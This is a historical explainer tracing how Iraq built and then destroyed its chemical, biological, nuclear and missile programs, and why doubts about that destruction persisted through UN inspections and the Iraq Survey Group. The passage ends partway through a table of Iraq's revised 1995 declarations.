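# Iraq's weapons of mass destruction: how belief in them outlived the programs

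## Iraq's weapons before 1991 and the terms of the ceasefire

Under Saddam Hussein, its president from 1979 to 2003, Iraq made chemical weapons and used them in war, and filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. It was also working toward a nuclear bomb when a US-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in early 1991. The nuclear program ended that year. By 1994 Iraq had also got rid of nearly all its chemical and biological weapons, partly in front of UN inspectors and partly in secret, and by its own account it destroyed many of the records too. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies nevertheless judged, in a joint paper called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons, and could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.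 The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led team that then searched the country, stated in the key findings of its main report (2004) that it had found no revived nuclear program, no biological weapons and only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to study the failure, concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments.

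Belief in Iraq's weapons of mass destruction lasted more than a decade after the weapons were gone. The weapons Iraq had before 1991 and the terms that ended the war over Kuwait are much of the reason.

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A stockpile is weapons in hand, a program is organized work to make them, a capability is the means to make them, whether or not those means are in use, and intent is the wish to have them. A country can have one of these without the others. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) judged that in March 2003 Iraq had no stockpile of mustard gas and showed no credible sign of a program to produce it. It also judged that Iraq's chemical industry could probably have produced large quantities within three to six months, and that Saddam had never given up the idea of starting again once sanctions ended.

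### The programs

Iraq's chemical weapons program was its first and its most advanced. The army's chemical corps opened a small laboratory near Baghdad in 1971. In 1975, an institute under the security services began building four production plants in the desert near Samarra, but the work stopped when the institute closed three years later. The war with Iran, which began in 1980, revived the program. Facing defeat by a much larger army, Iraq began large-scale work in 1981 behind a front called the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The front was plausible because Iraq's farms needed pesticides, and the equipment and raw materials for the pesticides of that period closely matched those for nerve agents.

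Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq made a total of about 3,850 tons of mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and the nerve agents tabun, sarin and VX. It loaded some 3,300 tons of this into about 130,000 shells, rockets, bombs and warheads, and by 1988 it had used more than 101,000 of them. These totals come from Iraq's own declarations, which UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, compiled in its *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006). Because mustard lingers, Iraqi planners meant it for ground they wanted to deny to an attacker. They meant sarin, which disperses quickly, for enemy positions that their own troops were about to cross.

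The Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs* dates Iraq's first use of mustard to mid-1983 and of tabun to March 1984, which made Iraq the first country to use a nerve agent in war. UN Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar formally accused Iraq of using chemical weapons in March 1986. The attacks continued until the fighting with Iran stopped in August 1988. Iraq also used mustard and tabun on a large scale against the Kurds in northern Iraq, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Chemical Overview*.

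The quality of Iraq's chemical weapons lagged well behind their quantity. Its tabun averaged only 50 to 60 percent purity, and during the war the program could not make weapons good enough to keep in reserve. After 1988 the chemists turned to VX and to binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous components apart until shortly before use. Agent quality matters for the later argument over missing shells, because UNMOVIC judged that a shell surviving from those years might still contain potent mustard, while others would hold only degraded agent or residue.

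The biological program was smaller and far better hidden. It began in the 1970s, faltered, and revived in 1985 at the height of the war with Iran. In April 1990 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered the agents turned into weapons as fast as possible. By January 1991 Iraq had produced large quantities of anthrax, botulinum toxin, aflatoxin and the bacterium that causes gas gangrene, along with a little ricin. It later declared that it had filled 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads, though the ISG considered the evidence for the number of bombs uncertain. In 1991 coalition aircraft destroyed every biological site the coalition knew of, but the main factory, Al Hakam, survived the war with its purpose undiscovered. Iraq passed it off as a plant for biological pesticides and single-cell protein, and did not admit to the offensive program until 1995.

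Iraq's nuclear program dates from the years after the Ba'ath party took power in 1968. Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976, and Israel bombed it in 1981. By then Iraq had begun to pursue another way to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which means raising the share of the rare isotope uranium-235 until the metal can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Iraqi scientists tried several methods at once. In electromagnetic isotope separation, strong magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. In a gas centrifuge, a rotor spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift toward the wall. The WMD Commission reported that Iraq had built four centrifuges by 1990, two of them with foreign help and imported carbon-fiber rotors. The commission's figures imply that making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year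 would have taken roughly 2,000 to 3,500 carbon-fiber machines.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to build a single bomb more quickly by extracting the highly enriched uranium already in its research-reactor fuel, which was under international safeguards. The war stopped this effort. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) judged that, even without the crash program, Iraq was within a few years of a weapon in January 1991.

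Iraq had missiles to carry such weapons. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 Scud-Bs, and Iraqi engineers had modified some of them into a longer-range version, the Al Husayn. Just before the 1991 war, Iraq dispersed 75 chemical and biological warheads for the Al Husayn to four sites.

### What Saddam believed the weapons had done

After the 2003 invasion the ISG questioned Saddam and many of his ministers in custody, and it reported their views in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004). Saddam believed that without chemical weapons, Iran's larger population and tolerance for casualties would have allowed its army to overrun his. Taha Yasin Ramadan, a vice president who was more independent-minded than most of Saddam's circle, agreed. Saddam also believed that the missile attacks on Tehran between February and April 1988, together with a ground offensive at Al Faw, had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire,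 and that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

Some of this is doubtful. The coalition had gone to war to free Kuwait and stopped once it had done so, which explains its decision without any fear of anthrax. The ISG also heard that in March 1991, with most of the provinces in revolt, Iraqi helicopters dropped sarin bombs on rebels in the south. The bombs were designed for fast aircraft at high altitude, and most of them probably failed to work properly. Hussein Kamil's office called to complain angrily. Even so, Saddam seems to have believed that chemical weapons helped save him that spring.

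What Saddam believed matters more here than whether he was right, and the evidence for it is fairly good. The ISG acknowledged that detainees facing trial had good reason to shade their answers, but there is also a tape of Saddam in January 1991 telling Hussein Kamil and the air force commander to have the "germ and chemical warheads" ready, and naming Riyadh, Jeddah and all the cities of Israel as targets. (Iraq later told UN inspectors that the missile warheads were only for answering a nuclear attack on Baghdad.) After the defeat in Kuwait, Saddam still faced the danger he feared most, Iran, which Iraqi officials considered their principal enemy. According to UNMOVIC's compendium of Iraq's weapons programs, Iraq also cited the suspicion that Israel and Iran had such weapons as a motive for its own programs. Saddam therefore had strong reasons to give up as little as he could, and to be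 in no hurry to let his neighbors see what was left.

### The estimate of November 1990

The first large intelligence error about Iraq was an underestimate. In November 1990, with war approaching, US agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. According to the WMD Commission, analysts assumed that Iraq had far to go because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons program.

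After the war, defectors began to talk and inspectors went in. By early summer 1991 the inspectors had confronted Baghdad with evidence of enrichment components, and Iraq admitted to large enrichment programs, though not to the full extent of its centrifuge work. The agencies concluded that the effort had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". The old estimate was perhaps only a few years off on the date, but it was much further off on the scale of the effort and the range of methods. Iraq had hidden all of this from intelligence services that were looking for it.

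Analysts reasonably concluded from this that Iraq could conceal a large program, which meant that failing to find one was now only weak evidence that none existed. The WMD Commission found that the shock influenced US assessments through the early 1990s and beyond. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates US intelligence estimates, later said that analysts in 2002 worried they might be facing another surprise like the one in 1991.

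### Resolution 687

The war stopped at the end of February 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of a formal ceasefire, which tied the peace to disarmament in a fixed sequence of steps.

Iraq first had to give the UN, within fifteen days, a list of the locations, amounts and types of all its chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agent, the plants and laboratories that developed and made them, and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometers. A separate declaration, due at the same time, had to cover anything nuclear that could be used for a weapon. Iraq also had to accept immediate on-site inspections, both at the sites it declared and at any others the inspectors chose.

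Iraq then had to accept the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of the chemical and biological items and the missiles. It had to hand the chemical and biological items over to the inspectors and destroy the missiles itself while they watched. If Iraq destroyed weapons without inspectors present, it would not meet the terms, and nobody else would know the weapons were gone.

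The Council expected this work to go quickly. It gave the Secretary-General 45 days to draw up a plan, which had to call for Iraq to hand over weapons and destroy missiles within 45 days of the Council's approval. With prompt approval, that part would have been finished by early July 1991.

Monitoring was to follow, with no end date. Iraq had to pledge never again to use, develop, build or acquire the forbidden items, and the Secretary-General and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) each had 120 days to submit a plan for checking its compliance. The terms still allowed Iraq to build missiles that flew less than 150 kilometers, which kept its missile engineers and factories working. The ISG later judged that this had put Iraq in a position to move to longer ranges.

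In return for compliance, the Council offered to ease the sweeping trade sanctions it had imposed in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Under paragraph 22 of the resolution, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed "all actions" on disarmament. The ban on selling to Iraq already exempted food notified to the UN's sanctions committee, and the Council would review the rest of that ban every sixty days in light of Iraq's policies and practices more broadly. The arms embargo would stay in place until the Council decided otherwise.

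Iraq's National Assembly accepted the terms on 6 April, and the Council's president then confirmed that the formal ceasefire was in effect, according to United Nations records.

Paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 made no provision for lifting the ban on Iraqi oil exports in stages, so Iraq would have gained no relief by destroying nine-tenths of its weapons. The ban would end only when the Security Council agreed that Iraq had finished disarming. Iraq therefore had to disarm and also convince governments that had just fought it that nothing was left.

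### Inspectors and the arithmetic of proof

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), a new organization led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, handled the chemical, biological and missile work. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and the resolution gave it exclusive control of Iraq's weapons-usable nuclear material. UNSCOM assisted the IAEA and could choose undeclared sites for nuclear inspections as well as for its own. UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's role before inspections resumed in 2002.

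The inspectors' task was verification, which meant checking Iraq's claims against evidence that did not depend on its word. They could count, sample and destroy any weapons they had in front of them. For weapons that Iraq said it had already used, lost or destroyed, they needed a material balance. Whatever Iraq had made or imported had to equal the total of what it had used, what had been destroyed and what it still held. For example, Iraq declared that about 28,500 chemical munitions remained in January 1991. It said that the coalition destroyed some 5,500 of these during the war and that Iraq itself destroyed about 500. About 22,000 more were destroyed under UN supervision by 1994. That leaves about 500, which Iraq said it could not find.

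Those 500 munitions were unaccounted for, meaning only that there was no proof of what had happened to them. They may have been in a bunker or lost among ordinary shells, since Iraq had marked some chemical munitions as conventional and its army units handled both kinds. Even after 2003, former officials contradicted one another. One suggested that Iraq had kept about 500 artillery shells, while others insisted that it had destroyed them.

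The balance was also uncertain. UNMOVIC could not fully verify how many munitions Iraq had made or used, because complete production, storage and deployment records no longer existed, and Iraq had fired most of the munitions in eight years of war. Searching Iraqi depots could not establish how many it had fired. An error of one percent in the count of munitions used against Iran would shift the balance by about 1,000 munitions, twice the number that Iraq said it had lost.

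Factories posed a different problem because much of what they contained was dual-use, fit for both civilian and weapons work. A fermenter can grow a pesticide or anthrax. Iraq's phosphate and sulphur deposits, and the by-products of its oil industry, could supply farms or chemical weapons production, so inspectors also had to monitor parts of the petrochemical and mining industries. In the biological field alone, they ended up monitoring nearly 200 sites. Destroying every dual-use plant would have destroyed much of Iraq's civilian industry, but leaving them standing meant that Iraq would keep some weapons capability however honestly it disarmed. Outsiders would then have to judge what the owners of a working factory meant to do with it.

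## 1991 to 1995: most weapons destroyed, much of it in secret

In April 1991 Iraq declared part of its chemical weapons and missiles to the UN but left out its biological weapons and its nuclear weapons program. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that Hussein Kamil and Saddam's son Qusay had used military industry officials, the missile forces and the Republican Guard to hide the rest. Saddam at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years. If he had been right, Iraq could have given up some weapons, kept the others and waited out the embargo.

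UNSCOM eventually worked out how much Iraq had held back. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who by then led the commission, gave the Security Council the totals in June 1998. They appear in an unofficial transcript, *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation To The UN Security Council* (1998):

| Weapons | Declared to UNSCOM | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
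| Special (chemical or biological) missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Operational launchers | 5 | 9 |
| Non-operational launchers | 5 | 0 |
| Chemical weapons, empty and filled | 38,000 | 46,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0 | all |

Iraq had kept nearly two-thirds of its working missiles and launchers, and had declared every launcher that did not work. The figure in the chemical row is much larger than the 28,500 munitions Iraq said remained in January 1991 because it includes empty casings. Iraq said it had destroyed only about 500 filled munitions on its own. If both sets of figures are right, most of the 46,000 were either empty or reached the inspectors later.

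The inspections were more thorough than Baghdad had expected. In July 1991 Saddam ordered Hussein Kamil to destroy large numbers of the hidden weapons without telling the UN. Iraqi crews blew up missiles and warheads, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down other items. Inspectors, who were not present, later called this "unilateral destruction".

Iraq waited until March 1992 to admit to UNSCOM that it had held back some weapons, which it claimed to have destroyed the previous summer. It still did not disclose its biological weapons program.

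If Iraq had declared the weapons in July 1991, it would have had to admit that its April declaration was false. Butler told the Council that Iraq had also wanted to hide how far some of its programs had advanced. Iraq was destroying evidence as well as weapons, and it meant to keep factories, technical documents and scientists. Amir Al Sa'adi, a presidential adviser and former deputy head of military industry, later compared the damage Iraq suffered from the decision to destroy weapons secretly with the damage from invading Kuwait.

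### The nuclear program

Saddam ended the nuclear program in 1991, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that he ended any of the other programs. IAEA inspectors arrived that year hoping to trace a suspected centrifuge project and find the highly enriched uranium fuel from Iraq's research reactors. They feared Iraq had moved the fuel. Their unannounced inspections pressured Iraq into admitting to the program, and Iraq then had to destroy or surrender its parts.

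There was a lot to take apart. Garry Dillon, who later led the IAEA's team for Iraq, listed plants at Al Jesira that were to prepare uranium for industrial-scale enrichment, and laboratory work on separating isotopes by laser, chemical means and ion exchange.

The reactor fuel had been under IAEA safeguards before the war, so the agency could compare what Iraq presented with its own figures, an advantage UNSCOM seldom had. In October 1993 Iraq gave the IAEA information it had long asked for about foreign suppliers and sources of technical advice. *Nuclear inspections in Iraq*, by Lopez Lizana, Ouvrard and Takats, describes the flight that took the last of the highly enriched uranium out of Iraq in February 1994. The Independent gave the date as 12 February.

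By the time the inspectors left in 1998, the IAEA had destroyed, removed or disabled all of Iraq's means of making a useful amount of bomb material, according to an agency statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The IAEA had also accounted for all the nuclear material that mattered to the weapons program, and it saw no sign that Iraq had ever completed a weapon.

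Iraq did hide some remnants. Saddam had ordered his officials to preserve the program's documents, and some spent time in a railroad car that shuttled between Baghdad and western Iraq. Special Republican Guard units drove truckloads of aluminum and special steel, bought for centrifuges, from place to place to hide them from inspectors. The ISG also found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept papers and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they believed the work would resume.

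None of this amounted to a nuclear program. The ISG found no concerted effort to restart one after 1991 and judged that Iraq's nuclear expertise decayed afterward. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance*, an academic study of US policy, argues that the CIA focused on the small part of the program it did not know about and missed that the IAEA had dismantled the rest.

### Chemical weapons and missiles

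The inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's declared chemical weapons, finishing in 1994. According to the key findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock on its own in 1991, and there is no credible sign that it made chemical munitions again. The ISG attributed this restraint to Saddam's wish to end sanctions, or his fear of attack if anyone found such weapons.

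The second finding rests partly on an incomplete search. Iraq had too many conventional munitions for the investigators to examine them all, so they went to the places most likely to hold chemical weapons. They looked into 11 major depots and found no chemical weapons activity at the one in Musayyib, which before the invasion had seemed to have the strongest link to chemical weapons. Such a search could easily have missed a few shells, and old ones did turn up, but a large, usable stockpile would have been much harder to miss.

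Iraq took longer to destroy its missiles. At least three survived the destruction of summer 1991, and Iraq hid some missiles and parts until late that year to help it rebuild the force. The ISG found no evidence that Iraq kept any Scud or Scud-derived missiles after that. Iraqi officials said the same under questioning, and some documents supported them. The questions that remained in the 1990s were more often about missiles Iraq had built itself. One Iraqi record showed that the army had owned seven home-built Al Husayns. Iraq said these were training missiles and that it had since destroyed them. UNSCOM recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles but none from these seven. Iraq said it had secretly removed their remains from the debris.

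### Why the proof went with the weapons

An inspector who arrives a year after weapons were destroyed finds a pit of torn metal and has to work out how many shells it holds and of what kind. Without production records, he also cannot tell how many were made.

Butler's account of Al Alam, a site near Tikrit, shows how hard it could be to verify secret destruction. Iraq said it had blown up and buried parts for its home-built missile engines there in July 1991. UNSCOM estimated that this should have left 100 tonnes of material, but it could account for only 12. In late 1997 Iraq explained that it had dug up some of the parts in the spring of 1992 and melted them. The inspectors then looked for the ingots from this and four other rounds of melting, and could verify 50 of an estimated 200 tonnes. Iraq now said some of the material had gone into rivers and canals. That may well have been true,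 but UNSCOM had no way to confirm it.

Aerial photographs sometimes helped, though they were more useful for disproving an Iraqi account than for establishing what had happened. Iraq stated that 15 special warheads had arrived at Nibai, in the desert north of Baghdad, late on 8 July 1991, and that it destroyed them there the next day. It had a document to support this, but a photograph of the site taken on 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction under way. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July, then changed the date to October after UNSCOM produced photographs. Neither error means that Iraq still had the warheads or the launchers, and some of its other accounts proved correct.

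Iraq also tampered with the evidence. After the admission of March 1992, it scattered pieces of ordinary warheads at the sites where it said it had destroyed 45 special ones, to make the count of special warheads look complete. It acknowledged this only years later. Because of the planted pieces, inspectors could no longer trust the debris in the ground, which was often the only physical evidence left.

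In a letter to the Security Council in November 1997, Iraq said that it had kept no written or visual record of the destruction because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". This is hard to reconcile with the terms of Resolution 687, but it makes some sense if the government hoped nobody would ever learn the weapons had existed, since it would then have seen a written record as a danger. Once Iraq changed course and wanted credit for having disarmed, it needed the evidence it had not kept.

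### The anthrax and the 157 bombs

Iraq declared no biological weapons sites or materials in April and May 1991. In August it admitted to laboratory research at Salman Pak but denied having made any agent in bulk. It gave the first biological inspection team about 70 vials of bacteria and other microbial material from foreign culture collections. Iraqi staff had carried out a clean-up before the team arrived, according to UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003). At Al Hakam, inspectors found a plant that was producing, or trying to produce, yeast for animal feed.

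Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons but kept the means to make more. Between 1992 and 1994 it enlarged Al Hakam, installed home-built fermenters of five cubic meters and constructed buildings for 50-cubic-meter ones. The ISG judged that Iraq meant to resume making biological weapons when it could, and that it gave up the plan in late 1995, when its economy was at its lowest point and sanctions relief was at stake. In 1996, after admitting what Al Hakam was for, Iraq demolished the entire complex under UNSCOM supervision and destroyed more than 300 pieces of equipment. It also destroyed about 28 tons of growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) and ingredients from Al Hakam and four other storage sites.

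Iraq admitted to filling biological weapons only after Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan in August 1995. It said that in July and August 1991 it had destroyed 157 filled bombs at the Al Aziziyah firing range and 25 missile warheads at Nibai, and had dumped the remaining bulk agent, the liquid not yet loaded into weapons, at Al Hakam.

Inspectors found remains at the firing range, including intact bombs, but by June 1998 UNSCOM could verify the destruction of only 25 of the 157. Unexploded munitions made a full excavation too dangerous, and the only other support for Iraq's total was a diary. Laboratory tests on the contents of three recovered bombs did not match Iraq's account of what they held. One that should have held aflatoxin contained botulinum toxin.

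The starting figure was also uncertain. Iraq had made 1,359 bombs of this type, which could carry chemical or biological agent, between June and September 1990. It said that 1,242 went to its weapons plants or the air force and that it had melted the other 117 without filling them. UNSCOM could not verify this, and it had no evidence that production had stopped in September.

The count later improved, and by 2004 the ISG judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the bombs and all 25 warheads. Its investigators continued the UN's work at the range but found no more remains, so fragments of up to 25 bombs may still be in the ground. If any of those bombs escaped destruction, the agent inside would probably have degraded.

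The bulk agent was harder to trace because a liquid poured on the ground leaves no fragments to count. Samples that UNSCOM took at the Al Hakam dump in 1996 contained raised levels of anthrax spores. UNMOVIC concluded that Iraq had destroyed some of its agent where it said it had, but UNMOVIC could not establish how much.

Part of the reason came out only after the 2003 war. In 1991 the staff of Rihab Taha, who ran the bacterial side of the program, had dumped deactivated anthrax, and probably at least one other agent, at Ar Radwaniyah. Special Republican Guard barracks surrounded the site, which was within sight of one of Saddam's palaces. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, Iraqis said they had left the dumping out of the declarations mainly because they were afraid to let the regime's officials know. They did not reveal it until several months after the invasion. The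 Washington Times (2005) reported that Taha's silence in 2003 had added to the suspicions of those who believed Iraq still had biological weapons.

Iraq had probably also made thousands of liters of anthrax that it never declared. A former member of the program told the Iraq Survey Group that about 550 kilograms of growth medium which Iraq had reported as "lost" had gone into making it. Investigators could not confirm this with the senior people who should have known, so the account alone would be weak evidence for a firm conclusion. But it fits what UNSCOM had found in import records. In 1998 Butler told the Council that Iraq had left unreported enough yeast extract to grow three to four times the anthrax it had declared.

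The inspectors were therefore right to reject Iraq's account of its anthrax, which was still false when the war began. The missing growth medium was good evidence that Iraq had made more anthrax than it admitted, but much weaker evidence that Iraq still had it. The ISG saw only a very small chance that any of the undeclared anthrax had lasted until 2003.

### How the ISG reached its findings

Much of the inside story comes from the ISG, which worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final months, describes its work in *Finding the Truth*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal. The investigators began with a prewar list of more than 500 suspect sites. They found activities and materials that Iraq should have declared, but no stockpiles, and looters had reached many of the sites before them. People continued to offer tips about hidden weapons after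 the war, but these almost never led anywhere and often came from swindlers seeking a reward.

The group then began reconstructing what had happened. It sorted thousands of boxes of captured documents, including some forgeries, and interviewed hundreds of Iraqis. Senior detainees answered questions both in writing and in person. One FBI agent talked with Saddam for several hours a day over several months, listening for anything useful he let slip in casual conversation. The investigators used the oil ministry's books, which had survived in good order, to see where the regime had been putting its money.

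Fear of prosecution weakened the detainees' testimony. Many avoided sensitive subjects, repeated what their questioners already knew, or blamed people who were dead or had left the country. Scientists who were still free became harder to reach, first because US officials publicly suggested that weapons technicians might face trial, and later because insurgents might take revenge on them for helping. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004) notes that the ISG considered its access to information more limited, in most ways, than that of the prewar UN inspectors.

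These problems affect some findings more than others. The remains that inspectors dug up, the soil samples and the failure of a long search also support the conclusion that the stockpiles were gone. Detainees also had a reason to reveal any hidden arsenal they knew of, since that information would have been valuable to their captors. Findings about what Saddam intended to do later depend much more on what people said.

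### What Iraq kept

Some of Iraq's seed stock, the live cultures from which it grew biological agents, outlasted the weapons programs. Iraq declared that it had destroyed its working seed stock by the end of 1990, but Taha told the ISG that she had kept hers until early 1992, and another official still had some in 2003, when the ISG recovered it. Even a small sample can start a new culture, though Iraq would still have needed equipment and time to produce weapons.

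The Iraqi Intelligence Service also ran secret laboratories that Iraq never declared and that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC failed to detect. They worked mainly on poisons for intelligence operations, and until the mid-1990s a small team tested substances on people, killing them. Some of the laboratories had equipment that could have supported military research. Informants also said that one intelligence directorate had planned to make mustard gas and sarin. The ISG found no evidence that it had done so, but the regime had cleaned out many of the sites and looters had stripped others. The laboratories violated Iraq's obligations, but they were very far from the arsenal that Western governments had described.

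Missile work went further. After the inspectors left in 1998, Iraqi engineers designed three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers and a cruise missile with an intended range of 1,000 kilometers. None reached production, and reportedly only one got past the design stage. Iraq did produce a shorter-range missile, the Al Samud II, which also exceeded the 150-kilometer limit.

Iraq's most useful asset was probably its scientists. Saddam told officials in 1991 and 1992 to keep the important ones in the country, and many nuclear specialists moved to related jobs in military industry. His secretary, Abd Hamid Mahmud, wrote in custody that Saddam had wanted them to "preserve plans in their minds". Jafar Dhia Jafar, Saddam's former science adviser, thought this was the only step Iraq took to prepare for resuming the programs.

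The ISG based its estimate of three to six months for mustard gas on this expertise and on the chemicals and plants available in 2003. Nerve agent would have taken longer. One of Iraq's former specialists thought Iraq could make it within two years if it could import the necessary phosphorus compounds, but the ISG saw no credible sign that Iraq had tried to buy them in quantity. The ISG estimated that Iraq could have restarted an elementary biological weapons program in a few weeks to a few months. These estimates describe how quickly Iraq could have acted on a decision to start again, and the ISG found no sign that Saddam had made that decision.

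Whether Saddam would have revived the programs after sanctions ended is the most disputed part of the record. The ISG concluded that he wanted to. Mahmud said that Saddam had told him so in private. Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, expected the nuclear program to come first, but said that Saddam had never formally stated such an intention. Jafar expected all the programs to return, but had never heard Saddam say outright that they would. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister of military industry, wrote that Saddam had told senior officials several times that Iraq did not intend to go back to its old programs if the Security Council kept its promises. Huwaysh took those promises to mean the resolution's goal of a Middle East free of such weapons, so Saddam could easily have justified resuming the programs. In another interview, Huwaysh guessed that Iraq would have revived many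 of them within five years.

There was no written plan to rearm. Duelfer argues that nobody should expect one, because Saddam often left sensitive decisions unrecorded and his subordinates survived by guessing what he wanted. This describes the regime fairly, but it also means the lack of documents cannot count against the ISG's conclusion, which is a reason to hold that conclusion less firmly than the finding that the weapons were gone. Saddam probably did hope to rearm, since so many of his associates agreed on this, but it is unclear how much he would have risked to do it.

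Even without sanctions, Iraq would have remained under the monitoring that Resolution 687 required. David Kay, who led the ISG's search before Duelfer, told Arms Control Today that this monitoring would have caught a nuclear restart or industrial missile production, though it might have missed small-scale chemical or biological work.

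## 1995 to 1998: fuller disclosure brought less trust

In June 1995 UNSCOM was close to telling the Security Council that Iraq had disarmed in missiles and chemical weapons, two of UNSCOM's three fields. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June carried a report in which UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, expressed confidence that Iraq no longer had "any significant proscribed capability" in either field and that monitoring would catch an attempt to rebuild one. Some questions remained about components, materials and how much Iraqi engineers had learned, but UNSCOM saw no pattern in them to suggest that Iraq was hiding weapons.

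UNSCOM also accepted that Iraq's wars and its secret destruction of weapons and papers in 1991 had put a verified record of every item "beyond the realm of possibility". The inspectors therefore weighed each gap against what else they knew. For example, they had not traced all of Iraq's empty chemical munitions, but this worried them much less once they had a good idea of what had happened to the agent that would have filled them.

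Biological weapons were the exception. UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq had bought, or tried to buy, everything it needed to make biological agents, but Iraq's declaration of March 1995 described only a small defensive research effort with ten staff. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, told Ekéus that Iraq could settle the matter in late June if UNSCOM first closed the chemical and missile files and the IAEA closed the nuclear one. He was offering to disclose the biological program in exchange for progress toward lifting the oil embargo.

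Aziz was satisfied enough with the June report to go ahead, and on 1 July Iraq admitted making biological agents for offensive use but denied putting them into weapons. Later that month Saddam threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved to lift sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekéus a formal declaration that repeated the denial.

### Hussein Kamil's defection

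Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programs for years, left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and received asylum in Jordan. Within a week, Aziz had withdrawn the deadline and Iraq had invited the inspectors back. The United Nations' next *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated 11 October, contains UNSCOM's account of what followed.

Ekéus reached Baghdad on 17 August. Aziz told him that Kamil had hidden information about the programs without the knowledge of Iraq's senior leaders. Iraqi officials then disowned the biological declaration they had submitted thirteen days earlier. They now said that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the 1991 war. (Iraq later changed the number of bombs to 157.)

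Three days later Ekéus complained in public that he still had not received any documents. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, General Amir Rashid, the oil minister, asked Ekéus to stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamil. In a locked chicken house the inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some forbidden missile parts. The papers came to more than half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program.

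Iraq had claimed that it destroyed all such records in 1991. After the inspectors found the boxes, Iraqi officials admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their important documents and give them to the security services. UNSCOM called the find one of its most significant breakthroughs, but thought Iraq must have more. The boxes held no files from the headquarters of military industry or the defense ministry, and few of the production records that would have helped most with a material balance.

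On 22 August Ekéus met Kamil in Amman for about three hours, with Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile expert who took notes. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Kamil told them he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons and that "biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". When Zifferero asked whether any nuclear work was continuing, Kamil said no, but added that the blueprints still existed on microfiche.

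He also said that the Special Republican Guard was hiding two Scud launchers, one of them in pieces, in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear program. According to Kamil, Iraq had no missiles left for the launchers but had kept blueprints and molds for making more. When Smidovich asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamil answered that it was the first step toward returning to production. He added that staff of the military industries had taken documents home on orders, and told the inspectors, "I think you will have a new war of searches."

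Kamil was an unreliable witness, although few people were better placed to know and he had little reason to protect Saddam after breaking with him. When Smidovich asked about the destruction of the biological weapons, Kamil first said it happened after the inspectors arrived, then said it happened before. He denied that Iraq had started a crash nuclear program after August 1990, which Iraq had already admitted. He also said he remembered no renewed chemical weapons production before the 1991 war, except perhaps a minimal amount, but the documents from the farm showed that work on the nerve agent VX had continued until December 1990.

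The rest of the evidence has borne out Kamil's main claim, that the weapons were gone. But his interview remained confidential until Newsweek reported on it shortly before the 2003 invasion. In August 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney said that Iraq had resumed its pursuit of nuclear weapons, and cited testimony from defectors, including Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law. Kamil could not correct this account, because gunmen had killed him within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996.

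### New admissions and old conclusions

Iraq made further admissions through the autumn. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of 17 December 1995 gives more revisions, and together with the October report it shows how much Iraq's account had changed in nine months.

| Subject | Iraq's account before August 1995 | Iraq's account by December 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| VX produced | 260 kilograms, in 1988 | 1.8 tonnes in 1988 and 1.5 tonnes in 1990 |
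| Biological weapons | None filled | Bombs and 25 missile warheads filled |
| Missiles secretly destroyed in 1991 | 89 | 83 |
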